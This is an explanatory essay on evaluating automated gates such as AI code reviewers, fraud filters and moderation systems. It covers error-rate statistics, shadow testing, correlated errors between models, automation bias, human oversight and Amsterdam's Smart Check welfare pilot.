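Models detect bugs less reliably where a gate matters most. Opus 5 found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, but only 64.2 per cent of those that people noticed after merging. The agents' results fell by up to 25.5 per cent on private code from a large company, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the wider system. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because it was presented as working in both the author's description and a code comment.

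Models perform about as well in security reviews. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 265 real changes that had introduced security flaws into software such as Firefox. The models caught between 32.5 and 78.1 per cent of the flaws, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol caught the most. In 68 per cent of the misses, the model raised a concern about the right file but described a different flaw. A developer who received that report might fix the wrong thing, but a gate that blocked on any serious concern would still have stopped the change.

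Recall alone can't show whether a reviewer would make a good gate. Every change in CRBugBench has a bug, and Opus 5 made about six comments on each. If Opus 5 comments as often on harmless code, a gate that blocked every change with a comment would block almost everything.

Shen and colleagues tested pass-or-fail verdicts on both good and bad patches. At its high effort setting, Opus 5.5 passed 45 per cent of the wrong patches and rejected 6 per cent of the correct ones. Suppose 1,000 such patches arrive and 167 are wrong, the share the researchers found among comparable Django patches. The gate would stop 91 of the wrong ones, let 76 through and wrongly block about 48 good ones. The gate's true results may be better, because there are doubts about the labels. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a tool of this kind, so they had no obvious reason to make the gate look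 weak.

The newer results weaken the case for banning AI gates outright, but they don't support letting AI merge every change. The CRBugBench paper would allow merging without human review only for narrow changes where a mistake does little harm, which is roughly how Meta uses RADAR. It also advises companies to build the same kind of test from their own history by tracing confirmed bugs back to the changes that caused them. DoorDash, the delivery company, tests its code reviewer on 105 cases of its own and warns that the obvious signals from live use are misleading.

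### How many cases a rare error needs

Suppose people check 3,000 randomly chosen items that a gate passed and find that all of them are good. The true rate of wrongful passes could still be above zero. If 0.1 per cent of passed items were bad, the chance of finding no bad items in a sample of 3,000 would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The operator can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. In general, when a check finds no errors, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of items checked.

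A few errors raise the limit quickly.

| Errors found in 3,000 cases | The true rate could be as high as | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1%, with that many errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,750 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 10,500 |

The operator has to choose the number of cases before the test starts, because someone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck.

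Even a check of 3,000 passed items that finds no errors can be little help in telling a working gate from no gate. In the earlier example, with 1,000 frauds among a million payments, a gate that passed everything would have a wrongful-pass rate of only 0.1 per cent.

Testing the gate directly on bad items is more efficient than testing it on a random sample. If the gate catches around 80 per cent of bad items, about 250 of them are enough to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points. Where about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, finding 250 frauds by random sampling would mean labelling about 250,000 payments, so operators usually collect known frauds separately. But known frauds are only the ones somebody noticed, and the gate may do worse on the rest.

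A test set with extra fraud also overstates precision. Suppose it has 1,000 frauds and 1,000 good payments, and the gate blocks 800 of the frauds and 5 of the good payments. Its precision on the test set is 99.4 per cent. In live traffic with one fraud per thousand payments, the same gate's precision is 13.8 per cent. The operator should measure recall and the false positive rate separately, then combine them with the live base rate to calculate precision.

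Language models can give different verdicts on the same item, so they also need to be tested for consistency. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews and got the same verdict every time. But with only 20 repeats, up to about 16 per cent of verdicts could still change from one run to the next.

### Running the gate in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the gate judges real items as they arrive, but the existing process still decides what happens to them. The operator records each verdict with its score, the time it took and the model version, and hides the verdicts from the staff making the real decisions, who might otherwise copy them.

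Running the gate on live cases before its verdicts count shows the operator the current base rate, how many items the gate would block in a day, and how often it gives no verdict or gives one too late. Tests on past cases can't show these things. For payments, the trial should last long enough for disputes to arrive.

Shadow mode also allows a fair comparison with the existing process, because both judge the same items. Suppose they judge 20,000 posts.

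| | New gate passes | New gate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Existing process passes | 19,000 | 400 |
| Existing process blocks | 200 | 400 |

The new gate and the existing process disagree about 600 posts. Experienced reviewers judge those posts without knowing which process blocked them. They find that 100 of the 400 posts blocked only by the new gate broke the rules, as did 50 of the 200 blocked only by the existing process. The new gate therefore catches 50 more bad posts overall and wrongly blocks 150 more good ones. It is an improvement only if missing a bad post is more than three times as harmful as blocking a good one.

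Reviewers who only want to know which process is better can skip the 19,400 posts on which the two agree, because those posts don't affect the comparison. To learn how good either process is, they also need to check a random sample of those posts, since both processes could be wrong about the same one.

Shadow mode can't show how people will react to the gate. Because the gate blocks nothing in this mode, fraudsters have no reason to change their methods to get round it, and users have no blocks to appeal against.

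### When equally accurate models disagree

Two moderation models can be equally accurate and still reach different verdicts on many posts. If each judges 95 per cent of 10,000 posts correctly, each makes 500 mistakes. If half of those mistakes are on the same posts, the models disagree on 500 posts. If none are, they disagree on 1,000. Replacing one model with the other would reverse hundreds of verdicts without changing the accuracy figure, and an affected user could fairly call the result arbitrary.

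The same thing happens in code review. In CRBugBench, some newer models found more bugs overall but missed bugs that an older model had caught, with losses of up to 8.9 per cent. Opus 5 was an exception, losing at most 1.2 per cent.

An operator planning to change models should therefore count the verdicts the new model reverses, as well as comparing the totals. The operator should also check whether the reversals fall mainly on one language or group of users, which the totals would not show.

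### Meta's claim to make fewer mistakes than people

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) sets out a sensible testing policy. The company says it compares each AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, requires the system to meet accuracy benchmarks, and hands over enforcement only when the system has consistently beaten current methods in every test. It then introduces the system in phases.

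The post also gives some early results. A system for finding adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as people did, and its error rate was more than 60 per cent lower. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, though Meta does not say how many legitimate messages or accounts the system stopped.

In July, a Meta spokesman responded to users who said that automated systems had wrongly banned them. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports his claim that the new AI tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations. Meta hasn't said whether the tools and the staff judged the same posts. If the staff mostly handled cases that were too difficult for software, they would make more mistakes even if they were better judges.

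It is also unclear what counts as a mistake. Suppose 1,500 posts break the rules. Human staff remove 1,000 of them, miss 500 and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts, making 600 mistakes in total. An AI system that catches 10 per cent more violations removes 1,100 and misses 400. If it also makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes, it makes 522, of which 122 are wrongful removals. Both of Meta's figures would be true, but the system would remove 22 per cent more harmless posts than the staff did. If "mistakes" means only wrongful removals, the system catches more violations and removes fewer harmless posts.

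The test also needs to be large enough to detect an improvement. If staff are wrong about 5 per cent of posts, a system that makes 13 per cent fewer errors is wrong about 4.35 per cent. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 16,500 posts each for staff and the system if they judge separate samples. Meta may well have tested on far more, but it has not published the number.

To check the claim, a reader would need to know how Meta chose the posts, who decided the right answers and how often those people agreed with each other. The results should also report wrongful removals and missed violations separately, by language and by type of rule. Without these details, the 13 per cent figure is weak evidence about the risk to any particular user.

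### Starting on a small share of traffic

When the gate's verdicts first take effect, the operator should assign it a small random share of accounts, perhaps 1 per cent, and leave the rest with the existing process as a comparison group. It is better to assign whole accounts than single items, because each customer's items then always go through the same process. A code-review team can start with one repository or one kind of change.

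A small launch limits the harm a gate can do, but also how much its operators can learn. If the payment gate from the earlier example handles 1 per cent of a million daily payments, it gets about 10 frauds a day. On average it catches 8 of them and wrongly blocks about 50 good payments. A gate with a true recall of 80 per cent will catch 6 or fewer out of 10 about one day in eight, so one bad day is weak evidence of a drop in recall. A jump in the number of blocks is much easier to spot. The gate should block about 58 payments a day, and 100 would almost certainly mean something had changed.

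The operator could therefore decide to stop at once if the gate blocks more than 100 payments in a day. It could also decide to judge recall only after 100 confirmed frauds, which would take about ten days at this rate, plus the wait for disputes. The plan should also specify what result would justify moving to a larger share and who can switch the gate off.

People who set these limits after seeing the results will be tempted to set them where the gate passes. Shen and colleagues registered their limits for Opus 5.5 publicly before the main test. One required medium effort to cost at least 30 per cent less than high effort to count as a material saving. It cost 20 per cent less, and they reported that it failed. They had also decided that no setting could reject more than 6 correct patches, and they kept that limit when relabelling increased the number of correct patches from 30 to 35. They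 applied the same limit to the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, which exceeded it at medium effort by rejecting 7.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam followed much of this procedure with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, and stopped at the live pilot. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, reconstructs the project from the city's code, documents and test results.

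The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so wrongly selecting an applicant harms them. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as income, assets and housing, but not nationality or gender. It sent every application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that the city consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project.

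The training data came from past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. More than half of those cases were labelled as worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. If 7 per cent of applicants really needed investigation, and the scores were accurate on training data split evenly between the two labels, an applicant who scored 0.56 had only about a 9 per cent chance of needing it.

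Before the model went live, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so this was in effect a shadow test. The city measured bias by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, which was 17.7 per cent for people without Dutch nationality and 13.7 per cent for Dutch people. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

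Another reasonable measure gave the opposite result. Among the people the model flagged, it was wrong about 39.6 per cent of the Dutch and 33.3 per cent of the others. When groups differ in how often they need investigation, a model generally can't treat them equally on both measures, so an operator has to choose one before seeing the results. Amsterdam chose the share wrongly flagged because it cared most about who bore needless investigations.

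The city then retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases in which Western applicants had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants had not, and less weight to the reverse. The gap between those groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city said in *Researchworthiness*, a public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, that the model judged applications better than staff did and treated almost all groups more equally.

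The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the register. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Investigations increased, and the share that proved justified barely changed.

The extra investigations happened because the threshold was too low for a population with so few cases worth investigating, and the city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance, since a short pilot produces few errors in each group. If the model had wrongly flagged 100 women and 82 men from groups of equal size, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The retraining may also have overcorrected, or the applicants may have changed since 2022.

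The city had completely replaced the old screening during the pilot, so it couldn't compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications. That comparison mattered because the caseworkers were also biased, and in earlier data had wrongly investigated women more often than men. If caseworkers had kept screening a random half of the applications, the city could have seen whether the model was worse than the process it replaced.

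Amsterdam shelved Smart Check in late November 2023 because the retrained model was still biased, but in the opposite direction. The pilot had limited the harm a wrong flag could cause. One employee checked whether each flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

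## Adding a second check, by another model or by a person

A second check by another model, a fixed rule or a person can catch some of a gate's errors. It helps less when the two checks have correlated errors, meaning they tend to be wrong about the same items.

Suppose 1,000 bad items go through two checks, each of which misses 20 per cent of bad items when tested alone. The first check misses 200. If the errors are independent, the second misses 20 per cent of those 200, and 40 get through (4 per cent). If the second check instead misses 70 per cent of those 200, 140 get through (14 per cent).

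The operator also has to decide what happens when the checks disagree. The table adds 10,000 good items, of which each check wrongly blocks 5 per cent. In the correlated rows, the second check repeats 70 per cent of the first one's errors, both the bad items it passed and the good items it blocked.

| Rule | Errors | Bad items passed | Good items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | | 200 | 500 |
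| Block if either check objects | Independent | 40 | 975 |
| Block if either check objects | Correlated | 140 | 650 |
| Block only if both checks object | Independent | 360 | 25 |
| Block only if both checks object | Correlated | 260 | 350 |

Blocking an item when either check objects stops more bad items but also blocks more good ones. Blocking only when both object does the reverse, so it suits a gate whose main problem is wrongful blocks. Under either rule, the second check makes less difference when the two checks' errors are correlated. An operator who assumes the errors are independent will expect 40 bad items to get through, when the number may be 140.

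Testing each check separately can't show whether the two miss the same bad items, because each misses 20 per cent either way. The operator has to collect bad items that the first check passed and see how many the second one catches.

### Does a different model catch different errors?

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. In the main comparison, a fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors and missed 94. GPT-5.4, from a different developer, found 29 of those 94 and missed the other 65 (69 per cent). A second Claude session found only 8 of the 94. The first Claude session and GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent of all the errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for the two Claude sessions.

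The gain from adding GPT-5.4 may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different model. GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude sessions combined. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance. The automatic scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because it compared findings with Korean keywords and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

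A larger test found no benefit from mixing models. Yang and colleagues had an AI agent merge three reviews of each code change in CRBugBench, their collection of changes with known bugs. The merged reviews found 60.8 per cent of the bugs on average when they came from three runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 59.8 per cent when they came from three different models. A single run of GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3 per cent at less than a third of the cost. Instructing the single model to report more of its findings raised this to about 62.7 per cent at roughly the same cost, so an operator should try that before paying for a second model.

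Models from different companies share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. The wrong answers of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

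Newer models also share errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. They measured the similarity of two models by how well a program could compress their combined answers to other questions. After allowing for chance, shared wrong answers were about half as common among the least similar pairs as among the most similar. Even the least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would produce.

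These figures don't apply directly to a gate. A gate has only two main answers, so two models that are both wrong about an item always give the same wrong verdict. The operator needs to know how often both models get the same item wrong, and only a test on the operator's own cases can show that.

Taking a vote among many models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often went against it. A gate could instead block whenever any one model objects, but that could produce many wrongful blocks. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often judge correct code as failing its requirements.

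### Do models favour their own work?

A model may also judge its own work more leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate a code change more favourably when it appears earlier in the conversation as their own work than when they see the same change in a new session. A gate should therefore start each review in a new session, without the conversation that produced the code.

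There is weaker evidence that a model recognises and prefers its own code in a fresh session. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that many earlier measurements confused favouritism with quality, since a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. *Style, Not Self* (2026) allowed for this by having other models judge the same pairs of solutions. Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75 per cent of the time, while two other models chose Haiku's code about 64 per cent of the time. Much of the gap came from a preference for code with documentation. After the researchers gave all the code the same style, no significant preference remained.

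On GitHub, most AI reviews of AI-written code come from the product that wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents between January 2024 and April 2026, of which 248,641 had at least one AI review. In 208,145 of these, a product reviewed its own work, and in 45,269 a different product did (some had both). Reviews by a different product rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third.

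Products did not appear to approve their own work uncritically. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. But the changes differed in size and type, and a reviewer can leave many comments and still miss the one serious bug. The study's data did not identify which changes contained bugs, so they can't show whether authors and reviewers shared blind spots. They also didn't show whether people had reviewed the same changes, or whether two products were running the same underlying model. A reviewer sold under another brand name may therefore be less independent than the buyer expects.

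### Tests and fixed rules

Ordinary tests and rules fail for different reasons than a model does. A type checker verifies that a function expecting a number never receives a piece of text. It applies the same rule regardless of how tidy the code looks or what its author says about it. An automated test runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. Both miss problems that nobody wrote a check for, which a model can detect.

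AI reviewers mostly read code instead of running it. In the CRBugBench experiments, the agents ran code in only 8 per cent of their steps. They opened the file containing the bug in 95.6 per cent of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2 per cent. When they missed a bug, they had usually looked at the faulty code without seeing what was wrong. A test that runs the code can help most in these cases.

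A submission's description of its code can also sway an AI reviewer, and a second model that reads the same description may be swayed in the same way. Test results don't depend on the description. However, if an AI agent wrote both the code and its tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding of the task, so someone else should write the tests for important behaviour.

Payment and moderation gates can use fixed rules in the same way. A limit on how many times a card can be tried in a minute works even if every attempt looks normal to the model. Matching images against a bank of known images doesn't depend on how a model reads a caption, but it can go badly wrong if the bank contains a mistake, as it did with the Colombian police cartoon.

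### Automation bias

People may know things that a model doesn't, but the first check can influence them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a moderator removes a harmless post because the gate labeled it hateful. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a developer overlooks a bug that the AI reviewer missed.

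The size of the effect varies a lot. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public made an identification, saw advice from an AI and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias was 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment measured only errors of commission. Participants had also answered before they saw the advice, which probably made them harder to sway, whereas in many review queues people see the machine's verdict first.

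*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did the kind of task they do at work. Several of the nine studies used paid online workers who judged unfamiliar cases and had little reason to take care. These findings are more encouraging for a bank with experienced fraud analysts than for a moderation contractor that pays people to clear cases quickly.

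The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Yang and colleagues summarise an earlier controlled experiment in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. Even these experts shifted their attention towards the issues the AI had raised. They found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

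It is hard to predict how well a person and an AI would do together. In CRBugBench, people caught half of the bugs before merging and missed the other half. Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9 per cent of all the bugs, and the combined human and AI findings covered 82.1 per cent. If their errors had been independent, the pair would have missed about 14 per cent, but it missed 17.9 per cent. The true miss rate could be higher, because the calculation assumes that people would still catch the same bugs after reading the AI's review. It also leaves out bugs that no one ever found.

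### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Many laws treat a human reviewer as a safeguard, as the GDPR does for significant automated decisions. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, criticized this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After examining 41 policies, he argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight required, because they miss the algorithm's mistakes or overrule it in the wrong cases. He also argued that requiring human oversight anyway makes flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt a bad algorithm, cite the employee who signs off on each decision as a safeguard, and blame that employee when something goes wrong.

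Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be included in the process not only to correct errors but also to give reasons, preserve the dignity of those affected or take responsibility. A policy should therefore state which job the person has, and the system should be designed around that job. A suspended courier, for example, may value being able to explain the situation to a person even if that person is no more accurate than the software. But explaining does little for the courier if the person listening cannot lift the suspension.

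Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that human overseers are unreliable and argues that institutions should plan for it, for instance by making overseers justify their decisions and holding them accountable. Experiments also give some support to a more hopeful view than Green's, since experts doing familiar work show less automation bias. That finding doesn't fully answer Green, because a reviewer who rejects correct advice also fails.

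Green wrote about governments, but the demand for evidence applies equally to companies. A bank that says its analysts review every account closure should be able to show how often they catch the gate's mistakes. Green's argument doesn't justify removing the analysts, because then nobody would catch any of those mistakes.

### Why merge rates don't measure review quality

Several studies try to judge AI code reviewers by what happens to the pull requests they review. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests written by AI agents. Their main comparison covered those that had received comments but no formal approval or request for changes. In this group, 45.2 per cent of the 281 pull requests reviewed only by automated tools were merged, compared with 68.4 per cent of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. Chowdhury and colleagues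 conclude that these tools should support human reviewers rather than replace them.

That advice may be right, but merge rates are poor evidence for it, because a worse reviewer can have a higher merge rate. If 30 of 100 pull requests contain serious bugs, a perfect reviewer would let 70 merge, while a reviewer who approved everything would let all 100 merge.

Promising pull requests may also attract more human attention, since maintainers are more likely to comment on changes they want. In most projects, a change can't merge until a maintainer takes an interest. Many of the pull requests with only automated comments may have failed because nobody wanted them. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't establish a cause.

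The researchers also measured how much of the automated feedback was useful. Of the 98 pull requests that closed without merging after only automated review, 60.2 per cent received mostly noise, meaning that no more than 30 per cent of the comments mentioned a serious or important problem. The researchers identified these problems by searching for keywords, such as those for crashes and security flaws, so they could have missed useful comments that were worded differently. They didn't measure noise in merged pull requests, where it may have been just as common. More than a third of the 98 involved GitHub's security-scanning bot, so the results don't describe language models alone.

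### How developers answer AI comments

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on 341 Python projects and checked whether someone had marked each one as resolved. The share marked as resolved was 72.9 per cent for Copilot, 67.2 per cent for Cursor and 54.8 per cent for OpenAI's Codex.

The ranking doesn't show that Copilot was the best at finding bugs. About 88 per cent of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex were about code that did not work properly, compared with 18 per cent of Copilot's. Copilot commented more on documentation and alternative approaches. A developer can fix a misleading code comment in seconds but may need a day to fix a bug.

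"Resolved" is also an imperfect measure. A developer can mark a comment as resolved just to dismiss it, or fix the problem without marking it. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments in which the pull request's author had replied. The author accepted the comment in 114 of them, explained that the code was deliberately written that way in 112, and said the comment was wrong in 67. Only about 7 per cent of unresolved comments received any reply, so these discussions may not be typical.

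Comments that included a ready-made code change led to action 75.5 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for other comments. Accepting a change with one click is convenient, but it also makes it easier to accept a wrong one.

### What the reviewer sees, and when

The simplest defence against automation bias is to have reviewers decide for themselves before they see the gate's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. It takes longer, so it makes most sense for decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as closing an account or changing login code. The same precaution applies when the second reviewer is a model. Song describes an earlier pilot in which models that could see previous reviewers' conclusions merely confirmed them.

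A moderator who sees only posts the gate flagged as suspicious can infer its verdict on each one, even if that verdict is hidden. Mixing in some posts that the gate passed removes that clue and also helps reveal any it passed wrongly.

Explanations can make people rely on a machine more, but *Trusting the Tool* notes that they reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A fraud analyst can check a statement such as "this account received three payments that customers reported as fraud this week", especially if it links to the reports. A fluent paragraph about unusual behaviour is much harder to check. For code, a failing test is better evidence than a description of what might fail.

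*When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a team at Google that attaches an AI-written summary to every pull request, covering what it changes, what might break and how risky it is. The summary helps reviewers navigate a large change. But the experiment with expert developers suggests that a list of risks can draw attention away from risks that are not on it. A team could show the description of the change first, and the list of risks only after the reviewer has noted their own concerns.

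Whoever submits a pull request can supply some of what its reviewer needs. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) and found that they were willing to spend time on an AI-written pull request if it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. A gate can check for most of these before a person starts the review.

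The reviewer should also be someone other than the author. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that for 40.1 per cent of AI-written pull requests in public projects, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the AI for it. AI-written code appears to get more independent review than human-written code if researchers count that developer as a reviewer, and less if they count the developer as the author.

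### Cases per hour

Agarwal and colleagues also collected what practitioners write about review. A common complaint is that people skim when they have too much to read. One account describes an engineer with 200 AI-written pull requests in a sprint, a fixed period of work. If the sprint lasts two weeks, that allows 24 minutes for each, even if the engineer does nothing else. Practitioners also say that AI-written code looks polished, which makes reviewers less suspicious. These are opinions, not measurements, but Boonstra describes something similar at Google, where developers facing a stream of small requests began clicking "Approve" by reflex.

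An operator should time some careful reviews and use those times to set the workload, allowing for difficult cases and breaks. A target for cases per hour encourages reviewers to agree with the gate, because agreeing is usually quicker than justifying a disagreement. Speed is still worth monitoring, since someone who approves a 500-line change in 40 seconds hasn't read it.

### Planted test cases

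How often reviewers agree with the gate is weak evidence of how well they review. They might agree 99 per cent of the time because the gate is good or because they have stopped checking. Planting cases with known answers can show which is true. Airports already do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

Some planted cases should come with a wrong verdict from the gate, to test whether reviewers will overrule it. These should include both good items marked for blocking and bad items marked as safe. Staff should know that the operator plants cases, but not which ones, and the system must stop a planted case from taking effect if someone approves it.

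If a moderator reviews 120 cases a day and 2 per cent of them are planted, the moderator sees about 50 planted cases a month. If the moderator gets 10 of those wrong, the true error rate could be from about 11 to 33 per cent. That range is too wide to rank individual moderators on one month's results, but the combined results of a team of 20 would show clearly whether its reviews were improving. The operator can also hide the gate's verdict in half of the planted cases. If reviewers do better on that half, the verdict is misleading them.

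### The power to overrule

A reviewer's decision should take effect without a manager's approval, and disagreeing with the gate should take no more clicks than agreeing. The experiment with 2,784 people shows why even a little extra work matters. If reviewers must give a written reason for overruling the gate, they should also have to give one for agreeing with it.

A reviewer who sees the same mistake for the third time should also be able to suspend the rule behind it, or reach someone who can suspend it the same day, so that a case like the Colombian cartoon ends sooner.

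### Routing cases when there are too few reviewers

Reviewers should get the cases where they help most. For a scoring gate, those are the cases in the review band between its two thresholds. In code review, the work can also be divided by type of problem. In CRBugBench, people were better than AI at catching code that would be hard to maintain, while AI was better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. A team could have AI check every change for bugs and ask people to concentrate on design and on whether the project needs the change.

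A reviewer can also leave part of the review to a fixed check. Boonstra's team lets reviewers approve a change on the condition that its tests pass, which removed 12-hour waits caused by time-zone differences.

Suppose a gate holds 1,000 posts a day, 100 of which break the rules. Four moderators have six hours each, and a careful review takes three minutes, so they can review 480 posts carefully or spend about 86 seconds on each of the 1,000. Assume that careful review catches 80 per cent of the bad posts it covers and hurried review catches 50 per cent. If the 480 posts with the highest scores include 70 bad ones, careful review catches 56, compared with 50 for hurried review of everything. If the scores are less informative and those 480 include only 55 bad posts, careful review catches 44, fewer than the 50 from hurried review.

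The comparison leaves out wrongful blocks, which hurried reviewers probably also miss more often. If neither result is acceptable, the operator has to hire more reviewers or have the gate hold fewer posts.

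## Measuring errors once the gate is live

After launch, a gate's decisions determine which of its mistakes the operator can see. Disputed charges reveal fraud that the gate passed, but a blocked payment produces no such evidence of whether it was legitimate. This selective labels problem affects both how operators measure the current gate and how they train the next one.

### How retraining can confirm a gate's mistakes

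*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about fraud detection at Stripe, describes a model that blocked payments scoring above 50. A year later the team trained a new model in the same way, with the same inputs and amount of data. It did much worse, first on past payments and then in live use. The old model had been blocking suspicious payments for a year, so their outcomes were missing from the new training data. Fraudsters also change their methods, but Manapat did not think that could explain so large a fall.

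Suppose a shop's gate blocks all 1,000 orders addressed to hotels, of which 200 are fraudulent. If the engineers label all the blocked orders as fraud, the next model learns that hotel orders are always fraudulent, and the gate appears to make no mistakes on them. Pombal and colleagues' experiment with bank applications showed how severe this effect can be. If the engineers leave the blocked orders out instead, the next model's training data contains no hotel orders, so its scores for them are guesses. It may pass all 200 frauds, and once the disputes arrive, the model after that may block every hotel order again.

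Testing has the same weakness as training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research on lending algorithms which found that tests on approved applicants give a misleading picture of how accurate and fair the algorithms are for all applicants.

### Auditing what the gate passed

Operators of payment gates learn about much of the fraud they let through when cardholders dispute charges, but not all of it. Some cardholders never read their statements, and *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) points out that investigators have time for only some of the cases. In content moderation and code review, operators learn that a post or code change was wrongly passed only if somebody complains or something breaks. Operators therefore need to draw a random sample of passed items regularly and have people judge them without seeing the gate's score.

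The gate in the million-payment example passed 994,205 payments, 200 of them fraudulent, so a simple random sample of 3,000 would more likely than not contain no fraud. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold works better. If the 50,000 highest-scoring passed payments contain 150 of the frauds, a sample of 2,000 from that group should find about 6. Because the operator checked one payment in 25, each fraud found stands for 25 in the group, giving an estimate of 150. The operator still needs a smaller sample from the rest, because operators know least about fraud that receives very low scores.

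### Releasing a few blocked payments at random

The same gate blocked 5,795 payments, but its operator doesn't know that 800 of them were fraudulent. If the operator let through a random 2 per cent of the blocked payments, or about 116, about 16 would be fraudulent, which would cost €1,600 at €100 each. The other 100 would be from honest customers, and not blocking them would save about €500, so the net cost would be about €1,100.

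Once the time for disputes has passed, the operator can estimate that 86 per cent of the blocked payments were honest, give or take 6 percentage points. Each blocked payment had a 1 in 50 chance of release, so the 16 frauds among the released payments represent about 800 blocked frauds. The gate passed another 200 frauds by mistake, so it caught about 800 of 1,000, a recall of 80 per cent. Because this estimate is based on only 16 released frauds, the true recall could be anywhere from about 69 to 85 per cent.

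The procedure has to follow a few rules to work:

1. The gate reaches its normal verdict first, and a random draw then decides whether to release the payment.
2. The system records the score, the original verdict, the chance of release and what actually happened.
3. Later checks leave released payments alone. If an analyst spots one and stops it, the operator loses the label.
4. The operator keeps released frauds separate from those the gate passed by mistake, because counting them in both groups would distort the recall.

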